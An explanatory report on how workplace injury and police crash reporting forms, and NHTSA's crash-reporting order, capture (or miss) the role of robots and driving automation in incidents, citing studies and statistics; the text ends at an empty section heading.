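# Designing harm reporting forms that record the part a machine played in an incident

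## What an incident form records about a machine

An incident report is a written record of an event that harmed someone or nearly did. Police officers write them after road crashes, hospital staff after medical injuries, and employers after accidents at work. Most reports follow a form with a set of questions, called fields. Many fields allow only a fixed list of answers, called codes. The form usually also has space for a free-text account, called the narrative. Public bodies count the reports and use the totals to decide which products to recall, which rules to write and where to send inspectors.

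Many of these events now involve an automated system, meaning any software or machine that acts, decides or advises in place of a person or alongside one, whether or not it uses machine learning. Examples include a car's steering software, a warehouse robot and a program that flags suspicious scans. Whether anyone can later find out that such a system was involved, and what it did, depends heavily on the form. Investigators can reconstruct a single grave case, but nobody does that for the thousands of ordinary ones, and the form is often the only record of them that survives.

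### From event to statistic

In an invented case, a driverless cart carries stock around a warehouse. A fallen box blocks its usual aisle, so its software picks another route and the cart comes round a corner where it does not normally run. A worker collecting orders there steps back out of its way, catches her heel on an empty pallet and breaks her wrist in the fall. The cart, which has not touched her, brakes, waits until its sensors register a clear path, and drives on.

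The evidence of the cart's role is best at that moment. The cart's log shows the change of route, the speed and the braking, and the worker remembers what made her step back. But the cart may overwrite the log within days, and nobody at the scene has an obvious reason to save it.

Someone then has to notice the incident. A supervisor who arrives two minutes later finds an injured worker and a pallet, but no cart. The worker may not mention the cart, especially if she expects to be blamed for standing in the wrong place, or she may bandage her wrist and tell nobody. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) calls the worker's own report the very first step of the process and identifies twenty US studies of how often and why workers skip it. Cases are also lost later in the process. *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness*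 (Marcum, Chin and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that the main US survey of employers misses 20% to 70% of the cases in workers' compensation files, which are themselves incomplete.

The trigger is the rule that decides which events someone must report. Triggers usually depend on severity, and a small change in the threshold can remove most of the cases. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims involving robots, of which only 159 kept the worker off the job for eight days or more. A reporting system with that threshold would have recorded about one in seven of them. The number of cases recorded also depends on who has to report, and to whom. In Brazil the health system received an average of 170,429 notifications of work-related injuries and diseases a year, while the Ministry of Social Security recorded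 651,341 over the same period, a gap that *Spatial Discrepancies Between Health and Social Security Reports* treats as a sign of underreporting.

If the broken wrist does meet the trigger, the supervisor becomes the reporter, the person who fills in the form. The supervisor enters the wrist as the body part, a fall as the type of event and a pallet as the object involved. The form has no field for automated systems, and the narrative reads, "Employee stepped back, tripped over pallet and fell on left hand." This account is true and about as long as such accounts get, since the Ohio narratives run from one to three sentences. The supervisor is writing so that the insurer will pay for the treatment, and the cart is irrelevant to that.

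A coder later sorts the report into a taxonomy, a full set of categories with rules for using them. For US work injuries this is the Occupational Injury and Illness Classification System (OIICS), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics maintains. Occupational Health & Safety's *New NIOSH Web Site Explains BLS Injury, Illness Coding System* (2009) describes its codes for the source of an injury, the object that directly produced it, and for a secondary source, an object that contributed to the event. The cart would fit as a secondary source. But the coder has only the narrative, and the cart is not in it. Even if the supervisor had written "stepped back from cart", the coder could not have known that nobody was pushing it.

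The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* shows that software assigned 84% of source codes and 79% of secondary source codes in the employer survey for survey year 2023. Automation has made it practical to code far more reports. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, has applied the codes to the narratives on its own injury forms for the first time, according to the National Demolition Association's *OSHA Releases 2023 Injury and Illness Data with Standardized Codes* (2025). Coding by hand is slow and prone to error, so this is probably an improvement. But neither a person nor a program can identify a machine, such as the cart, that the narrative omits.

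A year later, an analyst counts injuries involving driverless vehicles in warehouses. The total omits this one because it was recorded as a fall, although nobody lied or broke a rule.

### Counting deaths by searching for the word "robot"

When the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute, set out to count deaths at work involving robots, it had unusually good records, but the system for classifying them was weak. The government's census of fatal work injuries draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and official investigations, usually with at least two documents for each death. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, explains that no code for the source of an injury was exclusive to robots. Surgical robots, for instance, shared a code with X-ray machines and other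 medical equipment.

Layne therefore searched the narratives for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read the matches by hand. This method identified 41 deaths in 26 years. By comparison, the United States recorded 5,070 fatal work injuries in 2024 alone, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries Summary, 2024* (2026). In 36 of the 41 cases, the narrative contained the word "robot". The official codes placed 29 of the deaths under machinery, seven under vehicles and five elsewhere. The most common specific code, a leftover category for product assembly machinery, covered nine deaths, so an analyst could not have identified the full group from the codes alone.

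Layne believes the count is too low, because the search left out words such as "manipulator" and some narratives had too little detail to judge. Missing detail can also produce false trends. The narratives named the type of robot in 10 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 20 of the 22 after that. Mentions of maintenance work also rose, from 42% of cases to 73%. The bureau greatly enlarged the space for the narrative in 2011, and longer accounts tend to include more details, so the rise may not mean that maintenance became more dangerous. The total also depends on the method. In 2017 NIOSH had announced 61 robot-related deaths for 1992 to 2015, more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne does not explain the difference, but a broader search or a looser definition of a robot could account for it.

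The injury codes have changed since then, but it is unclear whether robots now have their own code. Layne wrote that the Bureau of Labor Statistics was exploring the idea. According to the bureau's *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC*, a new version of the taxonomy applies to injuries from 2023 onwards. The summary of the draft in the bureau's 2020 *Request for Comment* gave drones and self-driving vehicles as examples of additions and did not mention robots. A new code would not apply to earlier deaths unless someone recoded them. Suresh and colleagues, whose data end in 2020, still had to search by keyword. They got 2,399 matches, had three people review each one, and kept fewer than half.

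### Present, engaged, contributed

Suppose a form has a yes/no field for "automated system involved". A "yes" could mean any of three things. The system was *present* if it was installed or available. It was *engaged* if it was running or in use. It *contributed* if its behaviour helped bring about the harm.

In a variation of the invented case, the cart is in its usual aisle, twenty metres from the worker and moving away, when she trips over the pallet because she is looking at her scanner. The cart is still present and engaged, so a form that recorded only presence and engagement would have the same answers for both accidents, even though the cart contributed only to the first. To distinguish them, the report also has to include what the cart did and how the worker responded.

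Incident records filed under "robot" often don't show what part, if any, the robot played. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "Robot" include an April 2023 case titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes". In Ohio, a muscle strain from lifting a robot component could count as a robot-related claim. Reviewers of the Ohio claims concluded that the robot had power at the time in 48.5% of them and did not in 18.8%, but could not tell in the remaining 32.7%.

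The 41 deaths Layne found are clearer. In 32, the narrative describes direct contact with a robot moving under its own power, which is strong evidence that the robot contributed. The other nine are harder to interpret. Some may be similar deaths with poor descriptions, but Layne's rules would also have included a worker who fell from a height while servicing a robot, whether or not it was running.

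A record of whether a machine was engaged also needs a time. In one incident, a laser-guided forklift reactivated and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. A reporter could truthfully write that the forklift was operating or that it was not, depending on whether they were describing the moment of injury or the start of the task.

### Two meanings of "the machine caused it"

Even with contribution settled, the statement that the cart caused the injury can mean two things. It can mean that this fall would not have happened without the cart's behaviour. That is a claim about one event, and a form can gather evidence for it by recording where the cart was, what it did, and what the worker did next. The statement can also mean that using carts raises the rate of injury, which is a claim about many events. Reports alone are not enough to support that claim, however many there are or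 however detailed. The analyst also needs the exposure, meaning the amount of use during which harm could have occurred (hours of cart operation, say), and a comparison group, such as similar warehouses where people drive forklifts.

A machine can cause an injury without raising the overall rate of harm, and it can raise the rate without anyone being able to show that it caused a particular injury. Suppose the warehouse had replaced its forklifts with carts and injuries had then fallen by half, with nothing else changed. The cart that left its aisle would still have caused the worker's broken wrist, even though the carts had made the building safer. Or suppose the carts deliver stock faster than people did, so workers hurry to keep up and back strains rise by a fifth. The carts have then raised the rate of harm, but nobody could show that a cart caused any particular strain. A supervisor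 reporting one of those strains would honestly leave the carts out.

The Ohio claims show the limits of injury data without exposure data. Robot-related claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and Suresh and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that new safety standards may have helped. But they lacked reliable employee counts for all employers, so they could not calculate rates, and a drop in the number of people working near robots would have produced the same decline. They also cite a German study by Gihleb and colleagues, which found evidence that exposure to robots led to a 5% decline in disability. Robot injury reports could not have produced that figure, because it consists largely of harm that never occurred and so was never reported.

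### Finding defects and estimating rates

These two meanings of cause correspond roughly to two purposes a form can serve. One is to find defects quickly. If the cart's software takes corners too fast, its maker should learn of it after three accidents rather than three hundred. The other is to estimate how often harm occurs, and whether it occurs more often with the machine than without it.

For finding defects, an incomplete report this week is more useful than a full one next year, and a suspicion is reason enough to file. Missing half the cases does limited damage, as long as some are reported. Detail matters most, especially the machine's model, its software version and what it did in the seconds before the incident. Suresh and colleagues suggest adding the robot's model number to injury reports. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) studied 77 robot accidents from OSHA's severe injury reports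 in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, and they call for more structured and detailed narratives.

Someone estimating rates needs nearly the opposite. They need reports of every event above a fixed threshold, including those with no machine nearby, because these supply the comparison. The form should have few enough fields that a tired supervisor answers all of them. A loose reporting trigger is a problem because publicity about carts would bring in more reports without any change in the number of accidents.

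When a new kind of machine appears, investigators looking for defects want a new code for it immediately, while statisticians want the codes to stay the same. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges that the overhaul of the US injury codes for 2023 broke the continuity of both the fatal and non-fatal series, so analysts cannot directly compare 2023 with 2022 to identify a trend.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how other sectors report incidents. It found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had left gaps and data that could not be compared, while transport had investigative boards that established the root causes of particular accidents. For AI incidents, it recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, with a standard classification and an independent investigating agency. That seems sensible, provided each report has a field for the channel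 it came through. Without that field, an analyst would be adding a near-complete count of some events to a self-selected sample of others.

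## Police crash reports

Police in the United States write up roughly six million road crashes a year, and many of the cars in them can now brake, steer or hold a speed without the driver. The Iowa Department of Transportation's *An Investigation of the Factors Surrounding Crashes of ADAS-Equipped Vehicles* cites a 2020 estimate that more than 90% of new vehicles had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and that half could control both steering and speed. Police reports would be an excellent source on how such equipment affects crashes if they recorded it reliably, but mostly they don't, partly because of the forms and partly because officers can find out little at the roadside.

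### From the roadside to the federal files

The officer arrives after the crash, makes the scene safe, talks to the drivers and any witnesses, and looks at the damage. The officer then fills in fields about the crash, each vehicle and each person, and adds a diagram and a narrative. The report goes into a state database, where staff ideally check it and correct any errors.

Some crashes never produce a police report, because many states require one only if someone was hurt or the damage exceeds a set sum. State officials surveyed for *State of the Practice of Crash Reporting in the U.S.* (Acharya, Rahman and Mekker, 2024) put that sum at $500 in New Jersey and $2,500 in Utah. The same minor damage can therefore require a report in New Jersey but not in Utah.

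Each state designs its own form. Some states use dozens of forms, according to *Undercounted is Underinvested*, a 2017 review by the National Safety Council, a non-profit safety organisation. To make the results easier to compare, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, publishes the Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria (MMUCC) with the association of state highway safety offices. The MMUCC is a voluntary list of recommended fields and codes. According to NHTSA's *Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria*, the first edition appeared in 1998 and the sixth in 2024, and states still differ in their definitions, fields, codes and reporting thresholds.

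NHTSA maintains two national files that draw on these reports. The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) covers every fatal crash on public roads, and the Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS) samples police-reported crashes of all severities. The agency uses them to set priorities, follow trends and judge whether safety standards work. Gaps in the police reports carry over into both files.

### The automation fields in the model form

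The fifth edition of NHTSA's model, published in 2017, has three automation fields for each vehicle. According to Acharya and colleagues, the officer records whether the vehicle has an automated system ("no", "yes" or "unknown"), the level of that system, and the level engaged at the time of the crash. The levels come from a scale maintained by SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| Code in the fifth edition | SAE level | Meaning |
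|---|---|---|
| "no automation" | 0 | The human drives, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking |
| "driver assistance" | 1 | The system steers or controls speed, and the human does the rest |
| "partial automation" | 2 | The system steers and controls speed while the human supervises |
| "conditional automation" | 3 | The system drives under set conditions, and the human takes over when it signals |
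| "high automation" | 4 | The system drives under set conditions and needs no human to take over |
| "full automation" | 5 | The system drives wherever a human could |
| "automation level unknown" | none | Presumably, the vehicle has automation but the officer cannot tell which level |
| "unknown" | none | Presumably, the officer cannot tell whether there is any automation |

A Level 2 system is driver assistance, because a human has to watch the road throughout. Engineers call a system at Level 3 or above an automated driving system, or ADS.

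The two fields on equipment record whether a system was present, and the field on the level engaged records whether it was running, but no field records whether it contributed to the crash. The fifth edition also covers the "request to intervene", the signal by which a system tells the driver to take over. A record that this signal came one second before impact, or never came, would be useful evidence that the system contributed. Michigan's and Ohio's officer manuals discuss the term, but neither state's form has a box for it.

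The phrase "at the time of the crash" is also a problem. A driver who sees a barrier coming and grabs the wheel will often switch off the steering assistance. If that happens a second before impact, an officer could truthfully enter "no automation" as the level engaged, even though the system had steered the car towards the barrier. The field would need to cover a time window before impact to capture such a case.

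The sixth edition probably didn't solve any of this. NHTSA's list of the edition's main new features doesn't include vehicle automation. The list is mostly about electronic reporting: information that the software fills in automatically, links to other state databases, and closer agreement with FARS and CRSS. NHTSA also relaxed the rules for deciding whether a state's field matches the model, which should make data easier to share but may let cruder codes count as a match.

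The database links could still help with automation. A car's equipment is mostly set at the factory, so there is little reason to ask the officer about it. A South Carolina official told Acharya and colleagues that officers currently had no way of knowing a vehicle's level of automation or what was in use, and suggested that the state collect the information when owners register their cars. A crash form could then fetch it automatically. The form would correctly record which features a car had, unless the maker had added or removed one by software update since registration, but it would not show which features were engaged at the time of the crash.

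### How many states have the fields

The National Safety Council reviewed one crash form from each of the 50 states in 2017, shortly before the fifth edition came out, and found none with a field for driver assistance technology. Its staff took the forms from NHTSA's website, asked state officials whether they were current, and marked each topic "yes" or "no" depending on whether the form had a specific field or code for it. A topic that could be recorded only in the narrative got a "no". Because some states used many forms, the Council treated its 50 as a sample, though it believed they were representative.

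Acharya and colleagues at Utah State University made the most detailed later count. They sent a questionnaire to officials responsible for crash reporting or automated vehicles in the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, and also read the states' forms and manuals. The replies date from May to September 2022, although the report came out in 2024. Nine states had some practice for recording automation, and 25 jurisdictions, including Puerto Rico, did not. The tally is blank for the other 18, including California, where companies have tested automated cars for years.

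Even the nine don't record the same things:

| State | Automation in the vehicle | Automation in use at the time of the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, Maine, Michigan, Mississippi | Six levels | Six levels |
| Nebraska | Every level that applies, up to five | Every level that applies, up to five |
| Ohio | Unclear, since the survey report contradicts itself | Six levels |
| Colorado | Six levels | Driver or automated system |
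| Arizona | Autonomous or not | Driver or automated system |
| Pennsylvania | Three levels, in the manual only | Not recorded |

Of the "nine states with a practice", eight had automation fields on their forms and Pennsylvania had none. An analyst who wanted the automation level engaged at the time of the crash could have combined data from six of the eight, but would still have had to decide how to handle Nebraska's multiple answers.

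The survey also has weaknesses. Acharya and colleagues describe the replies as general practice and conjecture, not official policy. Two Ohio agencies gave opposite answers on whether officers also describe automation in the narrative. Wisconsin completed the questionnaire, but its entry in the tally is blank. The officials also disagreed about which vehicles they were discussing. Some counted only Level 3 or Level 4 and above, some began at Level 0, and one wrote "No idea". The review of the forms is probably more reliable than the replies, at least where the forms were current.

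Of the 25 jurisdictions without a practice, 17 had revised their form or manual in 2018 or later, when the fifth edition was already available, and still left automation out. To make up for the missing field, Texas had staff read the narratives afterwards to identify automated vehicles, which works only if the officer mentioned the automation. Officials in Alaska and Nevada also pointed to the narrative. A Kansas official could not recall any mention of automation in a narrative in 15 years.

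Acharya and colleagues report that 19 of the 25 had definite plans to add automation, which seems too high. They name six with no plans and appear to have counted all the others as having them. But Idaho's official wrote that the state had no plan, Minnesota had no immediate plan, and Florida did not answer the question, so at most 16 had anything resembling a plan.

The number of states with automation fields has almost certainly risen since 2022. Oklahoma expected a new form in July 2022, and Texas expected one in January 2023 that would use the fifth edition's levels to record the automation engaged. Missouri had said in the survey that it would introduce a form with automation fields on 1 January 2024, and the Missouri State Highway Patrol's *2024 MUCR Field Specification for XML* (2024) bears that date. Nobody seems to have repeated the national count, so the current figure is unclear.

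The process is slow even in willing states. Iowa was waiting for the sixth edition, due in 2024, and expected its own form no earlier than 2026 because it first had to change the database and test everything. NHTSA has tentatively scheduled the next edition for 2029. If states wait for that edition and then take as long as Iowa, a code NHTSA adds in it will not appear in their data until about 2031.

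### What an officer can find out

A crash report form can include a field and still collect no information from it. Michigan was among the first states to adopt the three fields. Michigan State Police's *UD-10 Traffic Crash Reporting*, a guide for officers on the 2018 form, says that some drivers and officers may not be able to tell whether a vehicle has any automation. It therefore instructs officers to select "98-Unknown" until more explanation and training are available. An officer could reasonably have read this as an instruction to enter "unknown" for every car.

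That instruction was better than encouraging officers to guess, but it makes the answers hard to use. An "unknown" from an officer who questioned the driver and got nowhere looks the same as an "unknown" from one who never asked. "No automation" is potentially worse, because it can mean that the officer checked and found none, or that the officer never considered automation. Analysts can at least count the "unknown" answers, but they can't tell mistaken entries of "no automation" from correct ones.

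The Michigan guide also lists automatic emergency braking among common Level 1 systems. On the SAE scale, emergency braking alone is Level 0, since it acts only for a moment. An officer who followed the guide would therefore record automation in a car that had only emergency braking, even though the car has no automation under SAE's definitions.

Officers have few ways to tell whether a car has driver assistance. Such a car usually looks like any other. The vehicle identification number (VIN), which police routinely record, gives the make and model, but many of these systems are optional, so the number often does not reveal whether a particular car has them. Minnesota was still planning to use the VIN for this purpose. The driver may not know either, and the Iowa Department of Transportation warns that an interview can go wrong if the officer or the driver misunderstands the technology.

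Even the names of driver-assistance features are confusing. Trimble and Terry of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute interviewed police, carmakers and crash investigators for *Law Enforcement, First Responder and Crash Investigation Preparation for Automated Vehicle Technology* (2021), which lists six marketing names for adaptive cruise control, including "Distronic Plus" and "Traffic Aware Cruise Control". A driver who says "I had Distronic on" has answered precisely, but many officers could not translate that into a level of automation. Trimble and Terry found that many officers had learned about automated vehicles only from television news and internet videos, and that for some of them dealing with vehicles was a small part of the job.

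Michelle Reyes and Cheryl Roe of the University of Iowa questioned drivers and officers for *An Investigation of the Factors Surrounding Crashes and Near-Crashes of ADAS-Equipped Vehicles* (2025), a study for Iowa and Colorado. They surveyed 69 motorists who had been in a crash or near-crash, and a third did not know whether their car had automatic emergency steering. In the survey and interviews, some drivers confused one system with another or contradicted the owner's manual.

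Very few of the officers considered driver assistance when they investigated a crash. Those who didn't said that they had no training in it and that it made no difference, because the driver was responsible anyway. More than 80% of those surveyed wanted training, yet many already rated their understanding of these systems as high, especially collision warnings and adaptive cruise control. Some officers may therefore be confident in answers they have no good way of checking. Reyes and Roe recruited volunteers by email, social media and postcards, so their percentages may not hold for police in general, though the volunteers were probably at least as interested in the subject as their colleagues.

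How often officers get the answer wrong is unknown. Measuring that would mean comparing their entries with the makers' build records or the cars' own logs, but these surveys relied on what people said. King, Usman and colleagues, who surveyed 61 law enforcement officials working on crash investigations in Tennessee, argue that data from connected and automated vehicles, such as their path and the conditions just before impact, could also improve the account of what caused an individual crash. That is plausible for the minority of crashes that get a detailed investigation, but an officer clearing a minor collision from a busy road is not going to download a log.

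Officers also have little reason to try to record the use of driver assistance. Crash reports are used for traffic citations, insurance claims and court cases as well as prevention. The National Safety Council suggests that police more readily record illegal behaviour than risky but legal behaviour, and may not pursue factors that are difficult to observe or support in court. The Council was writing about factors such as fatigue, but using driver assistance is also legal, hard to observe, and hard to prove without data from the car.

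### How the codes point to the driver

If the officer does suspect the car, the form needs a place to record that. In NHTSA's *MMUCC Crash Report*, the sample form for the fifth edition, the field "Driver Actions at Time of Crash" has 16 specific codes, such as "Followed Too Closely", "Ran Red Light" and "Failed to Keep in Proper Lane", and the officer can choose up to four. The field for contributing circumstances in the vehicle has 13 specific codes, all for physical parts such as brakes, tires, mirrors and wipers. Neither list has a code for software that did the wrong thing while every part worked.

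One of the crashes that Reyes and Roe discussed with motorists involved a system that controlled both speed and lane position. The driver said the system failed to detect that the car was leaving its lane, then overcorrected while the driver struggled against it to control the steering wheel. The car left the road and rolled over. The researchers judged that the system had probably contributed to the crash.

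An officer with the model form could describe this crash quite accurately as "Failed to Keep in Proper Lane", "Over-Correcting/Over-Steering" and "Ran Off Roadway". All three are driver actions. For the vehicle, the officer could choose "Steering" or "Other", but an analyst would be unable to tell this crash from one caused by a broken steering part. If the officer also entered "partial automation" as the level engaged, the analyst would see a record of a running system and three driver errors, and would probably conclude that the driver had misused the system.

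Another interview concerned a car that braked hard on an interstate with no visible threat ahead, forcing the vehicle behind to take evasive action. The vehicles did not collide. If they had, the natural code for the driver behind would have been "Followed Too Closely". The driver in front would probably have been coded, correctly, as "No Contributing Action", and nothing in either list would have recorded that the car had braked by itself. These two incidents don't show how common such events are, because the researchers discussed only eleven incidents in interviews, and in others the driver credited emergency braking with preventing a crash.

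A driver can be responsible for a crash that would not have happened without the driver assistance system's behaviour. The human has to supervise a Level 2 system, so the officers who thought driver assistance was irrelevant may have been right for the purpose of writing a ticket. But analysts use the code for the driver's action as evidence of cause, although it records something close to responsibility.

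When nobody is in the driver's seat, there is no one to describe in the driver fields, and the automation fields record the system's level of automation but not what it did. If the car stopped in a live lane for no reason, the officer can probably record that only in the narrative.

### The 94% figure

Between 2005 and 2007, researchers investigated 5,470 crashes in depth for NHTSA's National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, a separate research project that did not rely on ordinary police forms. They assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in about 94% of the crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and it was unknown in another 2%. The critical reason is a code for the last error before the crash, but the 94% figure has become the best-known statistic about what causes crashes.

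The investigators first identified the event that made the crash unavoidable, such as a car crossing the centre line. The "critical reason" was the one immediate reason they chose for that event, often the last failure in a chain. They recorded other factors separately. In an invented example, a driver with worn tyres takes a wet bend slightly too fast, on a road where the warning sign has fallen down, and slides into a tree. The critical reason would probably be the driver's speed. New tyres or a standing sign might have prevented the crash, but the worn tyres and fallen sign would not count towards the shares for vehicles or the environment.

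NHTSA's 2015 summary of the results cautioned readers against treating the critical reason as the cause of the crash, or as a way of assigning fault to the driver, vehicle or environment. Many people ignored this warning. The National Safety Council's review restates the finding as "Errors made by the drivers – 94% of crashes". It also attributes 41% of crashes to recognition errors, such as inattention, and 33% to decision errors. In NHTSA's summary, those are percentages of only the crashes assigned to drivers, so the shares of all crashes are slightly lower.

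Even if human error causes 94% of crashes, it doesn't follow that removing the human would prevent 94% of them. The replacement would have to avoid all of those errors and add none of its own. The survey could not show whether it would, because investigators collected the data before cars with Level 2 driver assistance were on general sale.

The method would also give misleading results for such cars today. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to catch the system's mistakes. If the system steers towards a barrier and the driver doesn't correct it in time, the driver's failure comes last, so an investigator looking for the last failure would tend to assign the crash to the driver, however badly the system had behaved. A hundred crashes from the same software fault could all be recorded as driver recognition errors.

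Despite its wording of the 94% figure, the National Safety Council argues that investigators should keep asking why the driver erred. In its example, a driver fails to yield because he isn't looking at the road, and he isn't looking because he is reaching for a buzzing phone. The same reasoning would apply to a driver who looks away because the car has been steering itself without trouble for forty minutes, but the officer would have to know that the car had been doing so.

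### Crashes with and without automation on the same form

Despite these faults, police reports have an advantage over most reports about automated systems, because the criteria for filing one don't depend on the machine. An officer reports a crash because someone was hurt or the damage passed the threshold, whether the car was driving itself or was twenty years old with almost no electronics. The same form covers both, which gives analysts the comparison group they need to estimate rates. The officer also has no product to defend, unlike the companies that report their own crashes to NHTSA.

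In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, used police-reported crashes to derive benchmarks for judging the crash rates of automated driving systems. They present this as the kind of after-the-fact evaluation that researchers earlier applied to seatbelts and airbags. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but the approach avoids most of the problems with officers' answers. The company already knows which cars are its own, so it needs the police files only to measure how often people crash. Humans drive nearly all the cars in those files, so the poor automation fields hardly matter.

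Driver assistance is harder to study this way, because millions of private cars have it and their crashes are recorded in the same files as those of cars without it. Researchers have still used police-reported crashes to evaluate these systems. The Iowa Department of Transportation cites a 2015 study by Fildes and colleagues and a 2018 study by Cicchino, but notes that it is difficult to identify which cars had the equipment. In 2017, the National Safety Council proposed requiring carmakers to supply driver assistance data to NHTSA's VIN database. If they did so for each individual car, an analyst could look up the equipment of every car in a crash file, even when the officer hadn't asked about it. The analyst would still need data from the car itself to tell whether the system was running in the seconds before impact.

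## The US federal order on crashes with driving automation

An officer at the roadside usually can't tell whether a car was steering itself, but the company that built the system sometimes can. Since 2021, NHTSA has required certain companies to report crashes directly to it under Standing General Order 2021-01. Carmakers already sent the agency quarterly reports on some deaths and injuries. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that those reports did not identify cars with driving automation, and that companies filed them only if somebody had made a claim or alleged a defect. Under the order, a company must report a qualifying crash even if nobody blames the system.

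NHTSA's aim is to find safety defects, and the order suits that purpose much better than it suits estimating rates.

### Who has to report, and when

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It lists the companies that must report, including carmakers such as Ford and Tesla, robotaxi firms such as Waymo and Zoox, and suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice seeking approval to keep collecting the reports, puts the number at 106. Drivers, independent dealers and public bodies have no duty to report. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

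The duty to report starts when the company has "notice" of a crash, meaning any information about it, from any source and in any form. A news story, a lawsuit or a customer's phone call is enough, and the company must report even if it has not checked the facts. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, a company must update a report when it receives new information but need not take further steps to gather details. Some reports therefore stay incomplete, and companies don't report crashes they never hear about.

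The deadline depends on the outcome of the crash and the type of system. Five-day reports are due five calendar days after the company has notice of the crash, which may be long after it happened. Monthly reports are due on the 15th of the following month.

| Outcome of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system (ADS) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment | Five days | Five days |
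| A vehicle hits a vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
| An airbag goes off in any vehicle | Five days | Five days |
| A tow truck removes any vehicle | No report | Five days |
| Damage above $1,000, and none of the above | No report | Monthly |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the ADS vehicle crashed alone or hit something | No report | Monthly |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle | No report | No report |

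A vulnerable road user is anyone not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so the term covers motorcyclists as well as pedestrians and cyclists. NHTSA expects about 3,700 Level 2 reports a year and about 5,400 first reports of ADS crashes. Level 2 cars are far more common, so the ADS figure is larger mostly because the ADS thresholds are stricter and ADS companies can monitor their vehicles closely.

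### Engaged within 30 seconds

These outcomes make a crash reportable only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the moment it ended. "Engaged" includes an attempt to switch the system on, even if the system refused or the driver gave up halfway. This is sensible, because a driver who presses the button and wrongly believes that the car has taken over may be in more danger than one who never pressed it. NHTSA defends the 30 seconds on similar grounds, saying that control takes time to pass between car and driver and that drivers can be confused about which of them has it.

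Unlike the police field for the automation engaged, the window catches a system that switches off just before impact. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the closing report on the agency's investigation of Tesla's Level 2 system, Autopilot, describes 55 crashes in which the driver seems to have turned off the automatic steering by accident, by pulling on the wheel, while the speed control stayed on. The car then left its lane. In 43 of the 55, the crash came less than five seconds after the automatic steering turned off. A record of what was running at impact would have shown only a form of cruise control.

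There must also be a crash, which the order defines as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The car with the automated system doesn't have to touch anything, as long as its steering, braking, acceleration or other behaviour contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's impact. For example, if such a car brakes for no reason and the driver behind swerves into a barrier, the car's maker must report the crash if the outcome is serious enough. The order doesn't count a swerve that hits nothing as a crash, even if the automated system was at fault.

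### What changed between 2021 and 2025

NHTSA first issued the order in June 2021 and served it on 108 companies. An amendment that August made no substantive changes, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The 2023 and 2025 versions made larger changes.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious crash | One day | One day, or five if the only trigger was an airbag or a tow-away | Five days |
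| Level 2 crash with a tow-away and no other trigger | Reported | Reported | Not reported |
| Minor ADS crash | Reported monthly | Reported monthly | Reported monthly, unless damage is $1,000 or less and another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle |
| A month with nothing to report | Company confirms this | Company confirms this | No report |
| Two companies know of the same crash | Both report | Both report | One reports, unless the other has different information |
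| Fields for the system's version | One | Three | Apparently one |

The longer deadline probably does little harm. NHTSA found that its follow-up often began several days after a one-day report arrived, and that most companies contacted the agency anyway after a particularly noteworthy crash. Companies had also complained that the rule forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays. Duplicate reports had sometimes confused the agency, which could not always tell at once that two companies were describing the same crash.

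The loss of whole categories of crash matters more. The data no longer include crashes in which a Level 2 car leaves the road and is towed away, if no airbag deploys and nobody is taken to hospital. The wording on vulnerable road users also narrowed, from crashes that involved such a person in the 2023 version to crashes in which a vehicle hits one. A drop in Level 2 reports after June 2025 would therefore partly reflect the new rules. NHTSA publishes the later reports in separate files, which at least makes the break obvious.

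Ending the monthly confirmations saved paperwork but removed a check. If a company now files nothing for six months, an outsider can't tell whether it had no reportable crashes or failed to report them.

The triggers are complicated enough that specialists get them wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a federal investigation of two Ford crashes, mistakenly still lists a tow-away as a trigger for Level 2. In AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026), the association of state motor vehicle administrators reads the rule for minor ADS crashes as requiring both damage above $1,000 and an ADS vehicle that crashed alone or was the striking vehicle, but the order requires only one of the two. Some companies may well misread the rules too.

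### The fields about the machine

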